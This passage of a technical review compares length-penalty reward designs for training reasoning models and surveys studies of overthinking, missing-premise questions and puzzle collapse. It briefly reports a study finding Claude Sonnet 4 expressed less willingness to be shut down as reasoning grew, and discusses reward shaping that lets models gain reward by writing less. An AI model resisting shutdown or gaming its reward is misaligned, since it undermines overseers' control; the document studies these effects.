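ALP multiplies the nominal price by the solve rate, and several other designs do something similar. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, calculate the reward as

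$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi\rho}{2}\right) \times \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

where *ρ* is the solve rate, and "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts in the group. The term in brackets is 0 on a problem the model never solves, 0.08 at a solve rate of 25%, 0.29 at 50%, 0.62 at 75%, and 1 on a problem it always solves. The fraction changes the price as well. If the attempts at an easy problem range from 400 to 600 tokens and the model always solves it, each extra token costs 0.005. If the attempts at a hard problem range from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens and the solve rate is 25%, each costs about 0.00001, roughly 500 times less.

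*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow. Its length penalty applies only to the last 2,000 tokens of a 16,000-token limit, and for right answers the penalty is scaled by the solve rate. DDCA, the method in *Think Dense, Not Long*, also scales its penalty by the solve rate, and it compares the length of each right answer only with the lengths of other right answers.

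| Design | Nominal price for right answers | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ALP | Proportional to the solve rate, down to a small minimum | Same price |
| PACE | Rises from zero at a solve rate of 0% to its maximum at 100% | Same price |
| Apriel-Reasoner | Proportional to the solve rate, but only beyond 14,000 tokens | Full price beyond 14,000 tokens at any solve rate |
| DDCA | Proportional to the solve rate | No price |
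| CODA | Positive at solve rates above 75%, zero from 25% to 75%, negative below 25% | No price |

CODA goes furthest by rewarding longer correct answers on the hardest problems. When the model solves a problem only once in 16 attempts, length can raise the reward by up to 15%. Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding length on failed attempts, and the model wrote more without becoming more accurate. Training can evidently teach a model to write text that doesn't help, so long responses to hard problems don't prove that the extra tokens helped.

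### What the difficulty weights changed

One would expect these discounts to explain much of the gap between easy and hard problems. Two papers trained models with and without the discount, and found little effect on the gap between test sets:

| Model | Tokens on the harder test | Tokens on the easier test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apriel, same price for all problems | 11,100 (AIME 2025) | 1,500 (MMLU-Pro) | 7.4 |
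| Apriel, lower price on hard problems | 11,300 (AIME 2025) | 1,900 (MMLU-Pro) | 5.9 |
| DDCA without the solve rate | 8,992 (AIME 2025) | 3,044 (MATH-500) | 2.95 |
| DDCA with the solve rate | 9,616 (AIME 2025) | 3,248 (MATH-500) | 2.96 |

MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The discount on hard problems reduced the ratio for Apriel, because the model wrote about a quarter more on MMLU-Pro and only 2% more on the AIME. The ratio barely changed for DDCA. The discount had a larger effect on accuracy on the AIME, which rose from 71.7% to 78.3% for Apriel and from 21.9% to 26.5% for DDCA.

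Within the AIME, the discount did shift Apriel's token use towards hard problems. On the six problems that the fixed-price model solved less than a quarter of the time, right answers became 7% longer and wrong ones 21% longer. On the 19 it solved at least three quarters of the time, right answers became 6% shorter. Both groups are small, and because Pardinas and colleagues sorted the problems by the fixed-price model's results, that model may have had bad luck on some of the six.

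Comparisons with other baselines are just as mixed. Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model used 55% fewer tokens than its starting model on both the 2024 AIME and the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so the ratio of AIME tokens to GSM8K tokens stayed at about 18. In their smaller model, the ratio rose from 12 to 19. CODA raises the reward for long correct answers to hard problems, yet Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model used 8% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME than a model trained with ordinary GRPO. They report that their 8-billion-parameter model used more tokens on hard problems.

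Apriel-Reasoner also saved tokens where its penalty didn't apply. The penalty starts at 14,000 tokens, but the model's average response on MMLU-Pro fell from 3,500 tokens before training to 1,900 after it. Training also discarded any group of attempts that all earned the same reward, so an easy question had no direct effect on the model if all eight attempts were right and short enough to avoid the penalty.

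The savings on such questions must therefore have come from training on other problems. Pardinas and colleagues found that on the AIME the model took about as many reasoning steps as before, but used about 35% fewer tokens per step in correct responses. This looks like a terser style the model applies widely, which fits the habit explanation better than a separate calculation for each question. They didn't train a model without any length penalty, so the style may come more from the correctness reward or the 16,000-token limit than from the penalty.

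### Free failures

If a length penalty applies only to correct answers, the average penalty falls as the solve rate falls, even though the formula doesn't include the solve rate. In Arora and Zanette's reward, at the strength used for R1-Alpha, a right answer of average length loses 0.1 and a wrong one loses nothing. The average loss over 16 attempts is therefore about 0.1 if all are right and about 0.025 if only four are. ALP's penalty falls in much the same way by design, which may be why R1-Alpha came close to ALP's adaptation ratio.

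The worked example of priced spending showed that when the penalty doesn't apply to failed attempts, very long attempts at nearly hopeless problems can also be worthwhile. However, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

Some versions of GRPO add a further bias towards long failures. The training objective in *Think Dense, Not Long* divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in it, so a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly as a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens with the same score. Among correct attempts, the division reinforces each token more strongly in short ones. This could shorten successes and lengthen failures even without a length penalty. Since hard problems produce more failures, that alone could widen the gap in length between easy and hard problems. This is an inference from the formula,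 and it doesn't apply to versions of GRPO that leave out the division.

### Higher prices for consistent answers

Arora and Zanette's penalty also depends on how much the lengths of a model's answers vary. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, who call the method "Efficiently", give its reward for a right answer as

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \lambda \times s\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{average length}}{\text{spread of lengths}}\right)$$

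The function *s* rises from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones and equals 0.5 at the average length. The spread is the standard deviation of the lengths, and *λ* is 0.2 for R1-Alpha.

Suppose the model gives consistent answers to an easy problem, with a spread in length of 50 tokens. An answer 100 tokens longer than average is penalized 0.076 more than an average one. On a hard problem where the model tries many approaches and the spread is 2,000 tokens, the same 100 tokens add only 0.0025 to the penalty. The nominal penalty for the extra tokens is about thirty times higher on the easy problem, although nobody set a separate penalty for easy problems.

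Li and colleagues argue that this gap grows during training. As the model becomes confident on an easy problem, its answers become more alike, and the spread shrinks towards zero. In the extreme case, an answer one token longer than the rest counts as a serious outlier under the formula.

### A worked example of rescaling

GRPO normally divides by a second spread, that of the rewards. ALP shows how much this can matter, because its coefficient is only 10⁻⁷.

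The following figures are calculated, not measured in the ALP experiment, and they depend on two assumptions. The first is that the ambiguous symbol in the ALP formula means the length of the response. If it were a constant, every attempt in a group would get the same penalty, and subtracting the group's average would cancel it. The second is that the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Xiang and colleagues say that they used GRPO from the VeRL software library, but they don't say whether they kept this step.

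Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and their lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens. If all 16 are right, the penalty is the only source of differences in reward. It has a spread of

$$10^{-7} \times 1 \times 200 = 0.00002$$

GRPO divides the differences by this same number, so an answer 200 tokens longer than average scores −1 and one 200 tokens shorter scores +1. These scores are about as large as the ones for correctness in a group where half the attempts are right, which are about +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

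When half the attempts are right, the solve rate halves the penalty, so a 200-token difference in length changes the reward by 0.00001. The spread of the rewards is now about 0.5, because some attempts earn 1 and others 0. Length therefore contributes only 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002 to the score.

| Right answers out of 16 | Approximate spread of rewards | Effect of 200 tokens on the score |
|---|---|---|
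| 16 | 0.00002 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.00008 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | 0.00000125 | 1 |

The effective penalty per token is 50,000 times higher when all the attempts are right than when half are. ALP's formula accounts for a factor of two, and dividing by the spread of rewards accounts for the other 25,000. A single wrong answer among 16 attempts reduces the effective penalty about 13,000-fold.

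When all the attempts are right, the penalty coefficient cancels out. Making it ten times larger would multiply both the differences in reward and their spread by ten, leaving the scores unchanged. The size of the coefficient matters only in groups with both right and wrong attempts, and even there length has almost no influence under ALP.

ALP's reduction of the length penalty on hard problems also has no effect if every attempt fails. The nominal penalty per token is then a sixteenth of the penalty on a problem the model always solves, but length is again the only difference between attempts, so the division restores the penalty's full effect. A failed attempt 200 tokens shorter than average would get +1, and training would make it more likely.

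A larger penalty produces a smaller contrast. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a difference of 200 tokens would affect the score by about 0.04 when half the attempts are right and by 1 when all are, a 25-fold gap. Many programs add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, as Feng and colleagues do. With ALP's tiny penalty, the size of that constant matters. When all the attempts are right, a constant of 0.000001 would reduce the effect of 200 tokens only from 1 to 0.95, while a constant of 0.0001 would reduce it to 0.17.

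In a related result, Li and colleagues prove that if nearly all the attempts in a group are right, at least one right answer must get a score of zero or below, however small the length penalty is. As the penalty approaches zero, this happens to every right answer longer than the average right answer. In training, they found that even with a very weak penalty, the share of right answers with positive scores fell as the number of right answers in a group rose.

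### Too much adaptation

To avoid these problems, Li and colleagues designed Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \times \text{length} / \text{average length}}$$

With *α* at 0.33, the value GR³ uses, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75. A right answer half that length gets 0.86, one twice that length gets 0.60, and a wrong answer gets 0. Dividing by the average length still penalises each token less on problems that need long answers, but the average doesn't shrink towards zero when a model becomes consistent. GR³ also discards groups in which every attempt is right, where rescaling has its most extreme effect.

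Li and colleagues compared several training methods after 800 steps. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the ratio of tokens used on the 2024 AIME to tokens used on MATH-500.

| Method | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 | 2.2 |
| 4,000-token limit | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 | 2.4 |
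| 8,000-token limit | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 | 2.3 |
| Arora and Zanette, *λ* = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 7.1 |
| Arora and Zanette, *λ* = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 8.2 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 | 3.6 |

Judged by the ratio alone, the model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty at 0.2 is the most adaptive, but it is 27 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500 than the model trained without a penalty. Li and colleagues call this "difficulty over-adaptation", meaning the model cuts too much reasoning on easy problems and too little on hard ones. In one example, the model was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2*i* by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2*i* instead of −2 + 7*i*.

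Arora and Zanette's results suggest that the size of the penalty coefficient, *λ*, can have surprisingly little effect on token use. Raising *λ* twentyfold cut token use by only 6% on MATH-500 and increased it by 9% on the AIME. The coefficient did affect accuracy, which fell much further on MATH-500 at the higher value.

The loss of accuracy also does not look like a sensible trade for shorter answers. The penalty depends on how an answer's length compares with the others in its group, so half of them will be longer than the typical one whether they average 6,000 tokens or 1,000. A single answer is penalized less if it is shorter than the others, but shortening all of them does not reduce the average penalty. Under the *λ* = 0.2 reward, the standard model would have received about 0.70 per MATH-500 problem even if every right answer had taken the maximum penalty, while the over-adapted model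 could have received at most 0.605.

The damage may take a long time to build up. Xiang and colleagues chose the published R1-Alpha model for their comparison because its shorter responses hadn't lowered accuracy too much, so Arora and Zanette's method doesn't always cause such a collapse. Li and colleagues also tested on problems outside the training set, and some of the damage may have spread from problems where the pressure was stronger.

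### The opposite diagnosis

*Think Dense, Not Long*, from February 2026, argues that fixed penalties produce nearly the opposite pattern. It describes a "difficulty-penalty mismatch", in which applying the same penalty to every problem suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems but is too weak to remove waste on easy ones.

Its results fit only the part about hard problems. The paper tested a correct-only penalty proportional to length, trained with GRPO, on two small models:

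| Starting model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1,683 → 421 | 81.2% → 76.1% | 12,158 → 10,160 | 21.9% → 23.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,700 → 224 | 86.9% → 77.2% | 8,301 → 6,437 | 31.1% → 27.5% |

DeepScaleR lost accuracy on the AIME, as the mismatch argument predicts. But both models made their largest cuts on grade-school problems and lost more accuracy there, so the penalty was hardly too weak on easy problems. The penalty didn't divide length by its spread, which rules out Li and colleagues' explanation for over-adaptation, but dividing the rewards by their spread could still have caused it. The training problems all came from the AIME and other high-school competitions, though, so the grade-school results show that the shortening carried over to problems easier than any in training.

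The paper's other diagnosis, "dilution of the length baseline", concerns groups with many failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt uses 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Each right answer gets a reward of 0.6 and the group's average is 0.15, so a right answer is 0.45 above the average, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. The concern is that training then reinforces long, correct solutions to hard problems too weakly.

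Dividing by the spread of rewards removes the problem in this example. The spread is 0.26, and 0.45 ÷ 0.26 gives a score of +1.73, the same score a right answer would get in such a group without a length penalty. Dilution should therefore matter mainly in algorithms that skip the division. The paper's own test gives limited support for dilution, since the version with the diluted baseline shortened responses less than full DDCA did, rather than more.

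### Additive penalties and collapse

Li and colleagues found a more severe failure when they added a length term to the reward for right and wrong answers alike. At every strength they tried, responses quickly became much shorter and performance fell sharply. They also tried the penalty Moonshot AI used for its Kimi k1.5 model, which can apply to failed attempts too, but left out the results because training collapsed.

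Their explanation is that adding a length term to the reward lets the model raise its reward by writing less, even when it can't become more accurate. Multiplying by the term instead removes this option for wrong answers, because their reward stays at zero. Rescaling strengthens the incentive to write less, because if every attempt at a problem fails, the shortest failures get the highest scores.

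An added penalty doesn't always cause a collapse. ALP and PACE both apply one to failed attempts, and their models stayed accurate. ALP's training lasted only 100 steps. PACE's penalty falls to zero when every attempt fails. As a further safeguard, Feng and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model write the opening of each attempt early in training, up to 512 tokens, so that the model being trained couldn't skip the first steps of its reasoning.

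### Correctness first, brevity second

In all the designs in the first table, as well as in GR³ and Arora and Zanette's reward, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong answer to the same problem. With a coefficient as small as ALP's, length works like a tiebreaker, deciding the scores only when all the attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong.

Li and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they used GR³ to train chat models, with a second model scoring answer quality. Responses grew longer while quality improved and shorter once it levelled off. The final version of Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens on one chat test, almost the same as before training, and its score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Standard GRPO doubled the length and scored 90.6.

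A tie-break is a poor way to teach a model a steady trade-off between tokens and accuracy. In the ALP example, when half the attempts are right, 1,000 more tokens are worth using if they raise the chance of success by more than 0.005 percentage points. When all the attempts are right, the shortest answer scores highest, even if it skipped a check that would have prevented an occasional mistake. Skipping the check lowers the score only when a mistake occurs, and small groups often contain no mistakes. If the model is right 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 have none, and at 90%, 19% have none.

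Training may therefore keep shortening answers after they have started to become less reliable, until mistakes are frequent enough to offset the pressure to shorten. The resulting length would depend partly on the size of the group, though it might look like a standard of "good enough" that the model had adopted. With 64 attempts per problem and 95% accuracy, only 4% of groups would be free of mistakes. If this account is right, training with larger groups should lead models to write somewhat more on easy problems, but none of these papers tests that prediction.

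The evidence for restraint is no stronger. On hard problems, a tie-break puts almost no limit on token use. On easy ones, the over-adapted model technically met the definition of restraint, because it stopped when more reasoning would have greatly improved its accuracy for a small penalty. But a model that writes one garbled line about a rotation isn't following a useful limit. Anyone testing for restraint will have to show that the model could still use the extra tokens well and hasn't just lost the habit of careful work.

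The habit explanation gains the most support, because it doesn't require the model to have faced a consistent penalty. It still has to account for GR³, which made responses shorter and more accurate on both sets of problems, so training under an uneven penalty doesn't prevent a model from keeping the reasoning that helps. The penalty also doesn't create the whole pattern, since standard GRPO already gave a ratio of 2.2.

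A fairer test of how large a penalty a model will incur to use more tokens would apply the same penalty per token to every problem and to both failed and successful attempts. Like Dr. GRPO, it would not divide by the spread of rewards. A difference of 200 tokens would then have the same effect on the score in every group.

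## Whether spending stops when more thinking does not pay

Most length-penalty experiments use uneven penalties, so it is hard to say what price a model learned to respond to. But at any price above zero, a model engaged in priced resource-seeking should stop once more reasoning no longer helps, and should give up early on a hopeless problem. Testing this prediction requires measuring how much further tokens help and how many tokens the model uses when nobody controls the length of its reasoning.

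### How much further tokens help

In *When More Thinking Hurts* (April 2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues measured the benefit of additional tokens for two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-32B and s1-32B. They controlled the length of the reasoning with a token budget. If a model tried to finish before using its budget, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. When it reached the budget, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. They tested 32 budgets on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

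| Token budget | R1-32B accuracy | s1-32B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Each additional 500 tokens raised R1-32B's accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points between 500 and 2,000 tokens, and by 0.9 points between 6,000 and 8,000. Beyond 12,000 tokens, accuracy fell.

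Suppose every thousand tokens reduces the reward by 0.02, as in the earlier worked example. Another 500 tokens then reduce it by 0.01, so they are worthwhile only if they raise accuracy by more than one percentage point. R1-32B's average gains stay above that level up to about 4,000 tokens and then drop just below it. A priced resource-seeker would stop there with 46.5% of its answers correct, although continuing to 12,000 tokens would raise that to 55.8%. Under ALP's nominal penalty of at most 0.0001 per thousand tokens, it would continue to about 12,000.

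Zhou and colleagues also used MATH-500, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on the two easiest levels and about 8,000 on the hardest, with no penalty for length. Someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore still give the hardest problems roughly five times as many tokens as the easy ones.

The decline beyond 12,000 tokens is much less certain than the rise before it. R1-32B's loss of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. The researchers also counted how often its answer changed from one budget to the next. From 12,000 tokens on, they report 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That would leave 55 fewer problems solved, but the model had solved only about 33, so the counts can't be correct as described. The method may also cause some of the decline, because "Wait" can make a model reconsider an answer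 it was ready to give.

Such doubts sometimes lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the changes from right to wrong and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected its correct answer. On one counting problem, R1-32B had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had reasoned that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198.

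These budgets show how many tokens are useful, not how many R1-32B uses. When the researchers let it stop by itself on 560 AIME and MATH-500 problems, it wrote more than 8,000 tokens on 312 of them, more than the best budget for even the hardest MATH-500 level. If this result is typical, the model continues long after more thinking stops helping. But it got only about 55% of the problems right, well below the MATH-500 scores of the much smaller models that Xiang and colleagues started from. The sample or the grading must therefore be unusual, and the count of 312 may not hold elsewhere.

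Accuracy in this test fell from 71.9% for responses under 4,000 tokens to 44.7% for those over 12,000. Harder problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so this drop doesn't show that the extra tokens lowered accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues looked for warning signs in the reasoning, such as hesitation words, falling confidence and repeated changes of the intermediate answer. They report that stopping at these signs kept 97% of the peak accuracy with 60% of the computation. If so, R1-32B's reasoning contained useful information about when to stop, and the model did not use it. That fits habit better than restraint or priced resource-seeking.

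### Long reasoning about trivial questions

Comparing responses to different problems makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, largely avoided this by comparing longer and shorter responses to the same questions. "Inverse scaling" here means accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

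Gema and colleagues' simplest task tells the model that it has, say, an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant material, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. In their example, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with misleading numbers and another 2,500 with irrelevant computer code, each with one to five distractions.

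They varied length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for more or less reasoning with phrases such as "think harder" and, for most models, a token budget. In the natural version, they collected five responses to each question without setting a budget and ranked them from shortest to longest.

With misleading numbers, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, in both versions. DeepSeek-R1 did far worse in the natural version, where its accuracy with five distractions dropped from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest, but it showed no such drop in the controlled version. This suggests that many of DeepSeek-R1's long responses were long because it was already confused. Claude Opus 4's decline in the controlled version is better evidence that the reasoning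 itself reduced accuracy.

OpenAI's o3 resisted the distractions better, but it often got a trivial question wrong when the researchers worded it like a famous paradox. In the controlled version, it did better when more distractions made the paradox harder to recognize. Gema and colleagues think o3 took the familiar wording as a sign of a complex problem.

They also found failures on harder tasks. When models had to predict grades from several pieces of information, longer reasoning led some to shift from sensible assumptions to irrelevant features, although a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, the researchers report that longer reasoning made it harder for every model to stay focused. The researchers built these tasks to provoke failure, and accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, stayed high as reasoning grew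 longer.

The counting questions are a good test of priced spending because answering them takes no reasoning. Responses got longer as the researchers added distractions, although the question was no harder. In their reasoning, models reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractions, even though they had the information they needed to stop. This is evidence against the explanation that they were following the rule of priced spending but had misjudged the difficulty.

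Habit explains this more easily. Mathematics problems in training rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model could learn to keep working until it has used every number it is given. Gema and colleagues did see models try to use everything in the prompt. The behavior shows no sign of restraint, since a model with a firm limit on easy questions would have stopped at 2.

The study also covers self-preservation, another of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom list. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer, while most other models' answers to the safety questions stayed stable. Such statements are weak evidence of a drive, and they don't help determine whether a model uses tokens as a means to something else.

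### Questions with no answer

A question that lacks a necessary fact is the clearest case of a hopeless problem, because no amount of reasoning can supply the fact. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" They also paired the stories from 300 elementary-school problems with questions from other problems. Finally, they removed one necessary fact from each of 582 GSM8K problems and 58 MATH-500 problems, and checked by hand that the results were unsolvable.

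Each question in the GSM8K set can be compared directly with its complete original. In the table, a model "declined" if it identified the missing fact and either refused to answer or asked for more information.

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, fact missing | Declined when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
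| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |

The reasoning models wrote more than twice as much when a question was missing a fact, and most of them declined to answer less often than the ordinary models did. On the MATH-500 questions, DeepSeek-R1 went from 3,200 tokens to 7,268 and declined only 3.8% of the time. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

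DeepSeek-R1 usually expressed doubt early on that the question had an answer. Fan and colleagues split each response into steps at the blank lines and used GPT-4o to find the steps that expressed this doubt. On the GSM8K questions, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses expressed it at least once, first at about the second step on average. The average response had 54 steps, so most of it came after the first doubt. In those later steps, the model often reread the question or guessed what the user meant.

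Persistence on an unanswerable question is compatible with priced spending, even though it looks like evidence against it, because DeepSeek-R1's training did not penalize length. The training also used questions with known answers, so declining to answer would have scored zero. For a model trained this way, a guess after 3,000 tokens scores no worse than declining and might be right. The persistence does count against restraint, at least in these models, because a limit on effort should apply most easily where the model's reasoning already suggests that more effort is useless.

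A small training experiment gives more support to the habit explanation. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to imitate just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. Afterwards it wrote much longer responses to GSM8K questions, with a larger increase when a fact was missing, and it declined to answer less often. The training used only examples of long responses, with no reward and no penalty for using tokens, so a model can evidently learn the whole pattern by imitation.

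Fan and colleagues suspect that the original cause was too little pressure on length during reinforcement learning. A length penalty might help, but not one that applies only to correct answers, because unanswerable questions have none. Developers would probably also have to include such questions in training and reward the model for declining to answer them.

### Puzzles beyond a model's ability

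In other experiments, models seem to give up. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers over one another and rearranging stacks of blocks.

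The researchers collected 25 responses from each model for each puzzle size, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed to about zero, although they were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Priced spending would produce a rise followed by a fall if the penalty applies to failed attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern without any length penalty in its training, so a penalty can't explain why it stopped. Habit could produce the fall if the model had seen few long solutions to large puzzles and ran out of familiar things to write. Relatedly, Shojaee and colleagues suggest that a model's performance depends more on the solutions it met in training than on a puzzle's formal complexity.

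Stopping with tokens left suggests restraint only if more tokens would have helped, and they probably wouldn't have. When the researchers compared Claude and DeepSeek models with and without reasoning at equal amounts of computation, both kinds failed on the largest puzzles at every amount. Even giving the models a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not change the puzzle size at which they began to fail.

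Critics soon objected to the puzzles. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. Apple's researchers had included such cases in their tests and counted every response to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argue that their main finding still holds because models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

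The impossible crossings could have been a useful test of whether models give up. Lawsen claims the models received zeros for correctly identifying the puzzles as unsolvable, but gives no responses in which they did so. Fan and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the claim, because the reasoning models they tested often identified a question as unanswerable and answered it anyway.

Lawsen's other objection concerns the length of the answers. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If the model could have completed the list, it gave up a correct answer to keep its response short, which is about as close to restraint as anything in these experiments. It might also have been repeating a phrase people often use when they abbreviate.

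Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a solution for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. The collapse came at around 8 or 9 disks, so the models did not run out of space. Lawsen concludes that they misjudged their limits and stopped too soon. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models had made mistakes long before the end. With 8 disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early to save space can't explain an error made before the stop.

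A model that knows the method can still be very likely to fail at writing out a long list. If it gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it has less than a 0.005% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm numbers. A priced resource-seeker would be right to abandon the list and write the program. To make that choice, it would have to know how often it makes mistakes, which is harder than knowing how to solve the puzzle.

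Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reduced the problem of answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. They ran ten trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks. Total tokens fell at 8 disks and above, partly because a trial with an early mistake uses fewer requests. Tokens per request, which don't depend on the number of requests, also rose with the number of disks and then fell when the puzzle became too hard. The researchers interpret this drop as implicit recognition that the task is infeasible.

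When the researchers had two copies of the model take turns, the pair did worse and began to struggle at only 4 disks, but still used many tokens at every puzzle size. In most trials, it made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing. The researchers suggest that the two copies recognized the puzzle as solvable. A simpler explanation is that each request was for a small, legal step, with no sign that the whole attempt was failing. The same model gave up on the puzzle in one arrangement but persisted in the other. A general rule of stopping when more tokens bring too little benefit should have ended the loops if the model could tell that it was repeating itself, and the shared record of moves gave it a chance to notice.

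Their River Crossing results are evidence against a simple habit of writing more whenever a puzzle looks bigger. Among solvable cases, Gemini used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where it also failed most often. With 100 pairs and a four-person boat, it reliably found solutions of up to 200 moves without using many more tokens than on the simplest cases. Its token use followed difficulty more closely than size, which fits priced spending, though a habit of stopping once a solution works would have the same effect.

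All the models in these puzzle and missing-premise experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released far more capable ones, so the puzzle sizes at which these models failed are weak evidence about current systems.

### Hard problems after training with a length penalty

None of the experiments so far set out to compare models trained with and without a length penalty. Xiang and colleagues came closest, by plotting token use against solve rate. On all three test sets, the ALP model's average token use rose steadily with difficulty through the hardest group of problems, which it solved less than 20% of the time.

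ALP penalizes tokens in failed attempts, but its nominal penalty gives a model little reason to write less on hopeless problems. With 16 attempts per problem, a 4,096-token attempt at a problem the model never solves loses only about 0.000026 of reward, so the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is better than about one in 39,000. With a penalty this small, we would expect priced resource-seeking to produce the rising curve.

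But if the algorithm rescales rewards, the effective penalty on tokens should teach the model to fail quickly on problems it never solves. 100 training steps may have been too few for the model to learn this, or the training set may have had too few problems on which every attempt failed. The model may also have learned to give up only on the most hopeless problems, which the average for the hardest group could hide because that group mixes problems the model never solved with others it solved almost one time in five. Separate token counts for the two would be more useful than the average.

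L1-Max, by contrast, used fewer tokens on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty in some of the test sets. Its training did not favor failing quickly, because a wrong answer received no reward at any length, so the drop probably does not mean that L1-Max had learned to recognize hopeless problems. Its prompt also stated a maximum length, unlike the ALP model's.

The short responses could instead be causing the low solve rate. If L1-Max tends to answer too soon on certain problems, it will often get them wrong, and they will then count among its hardest. Xiang and colleagues say that L1-Max saves tokens where more computation would be most valuable, but they don't test this by making the model continue its short attempts. If longer attempts did succeed much more often, L1-Max would be giving up gains well worth the tokens, which could be restraint or a poor estimate of its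 own chances.

Results from the starting model, DeepScaleR, don't show whether token use falls when more thinking stops helping, because its AIME responses ran so close to the token cap that the cap could have hidden a drop on the hardest problems.

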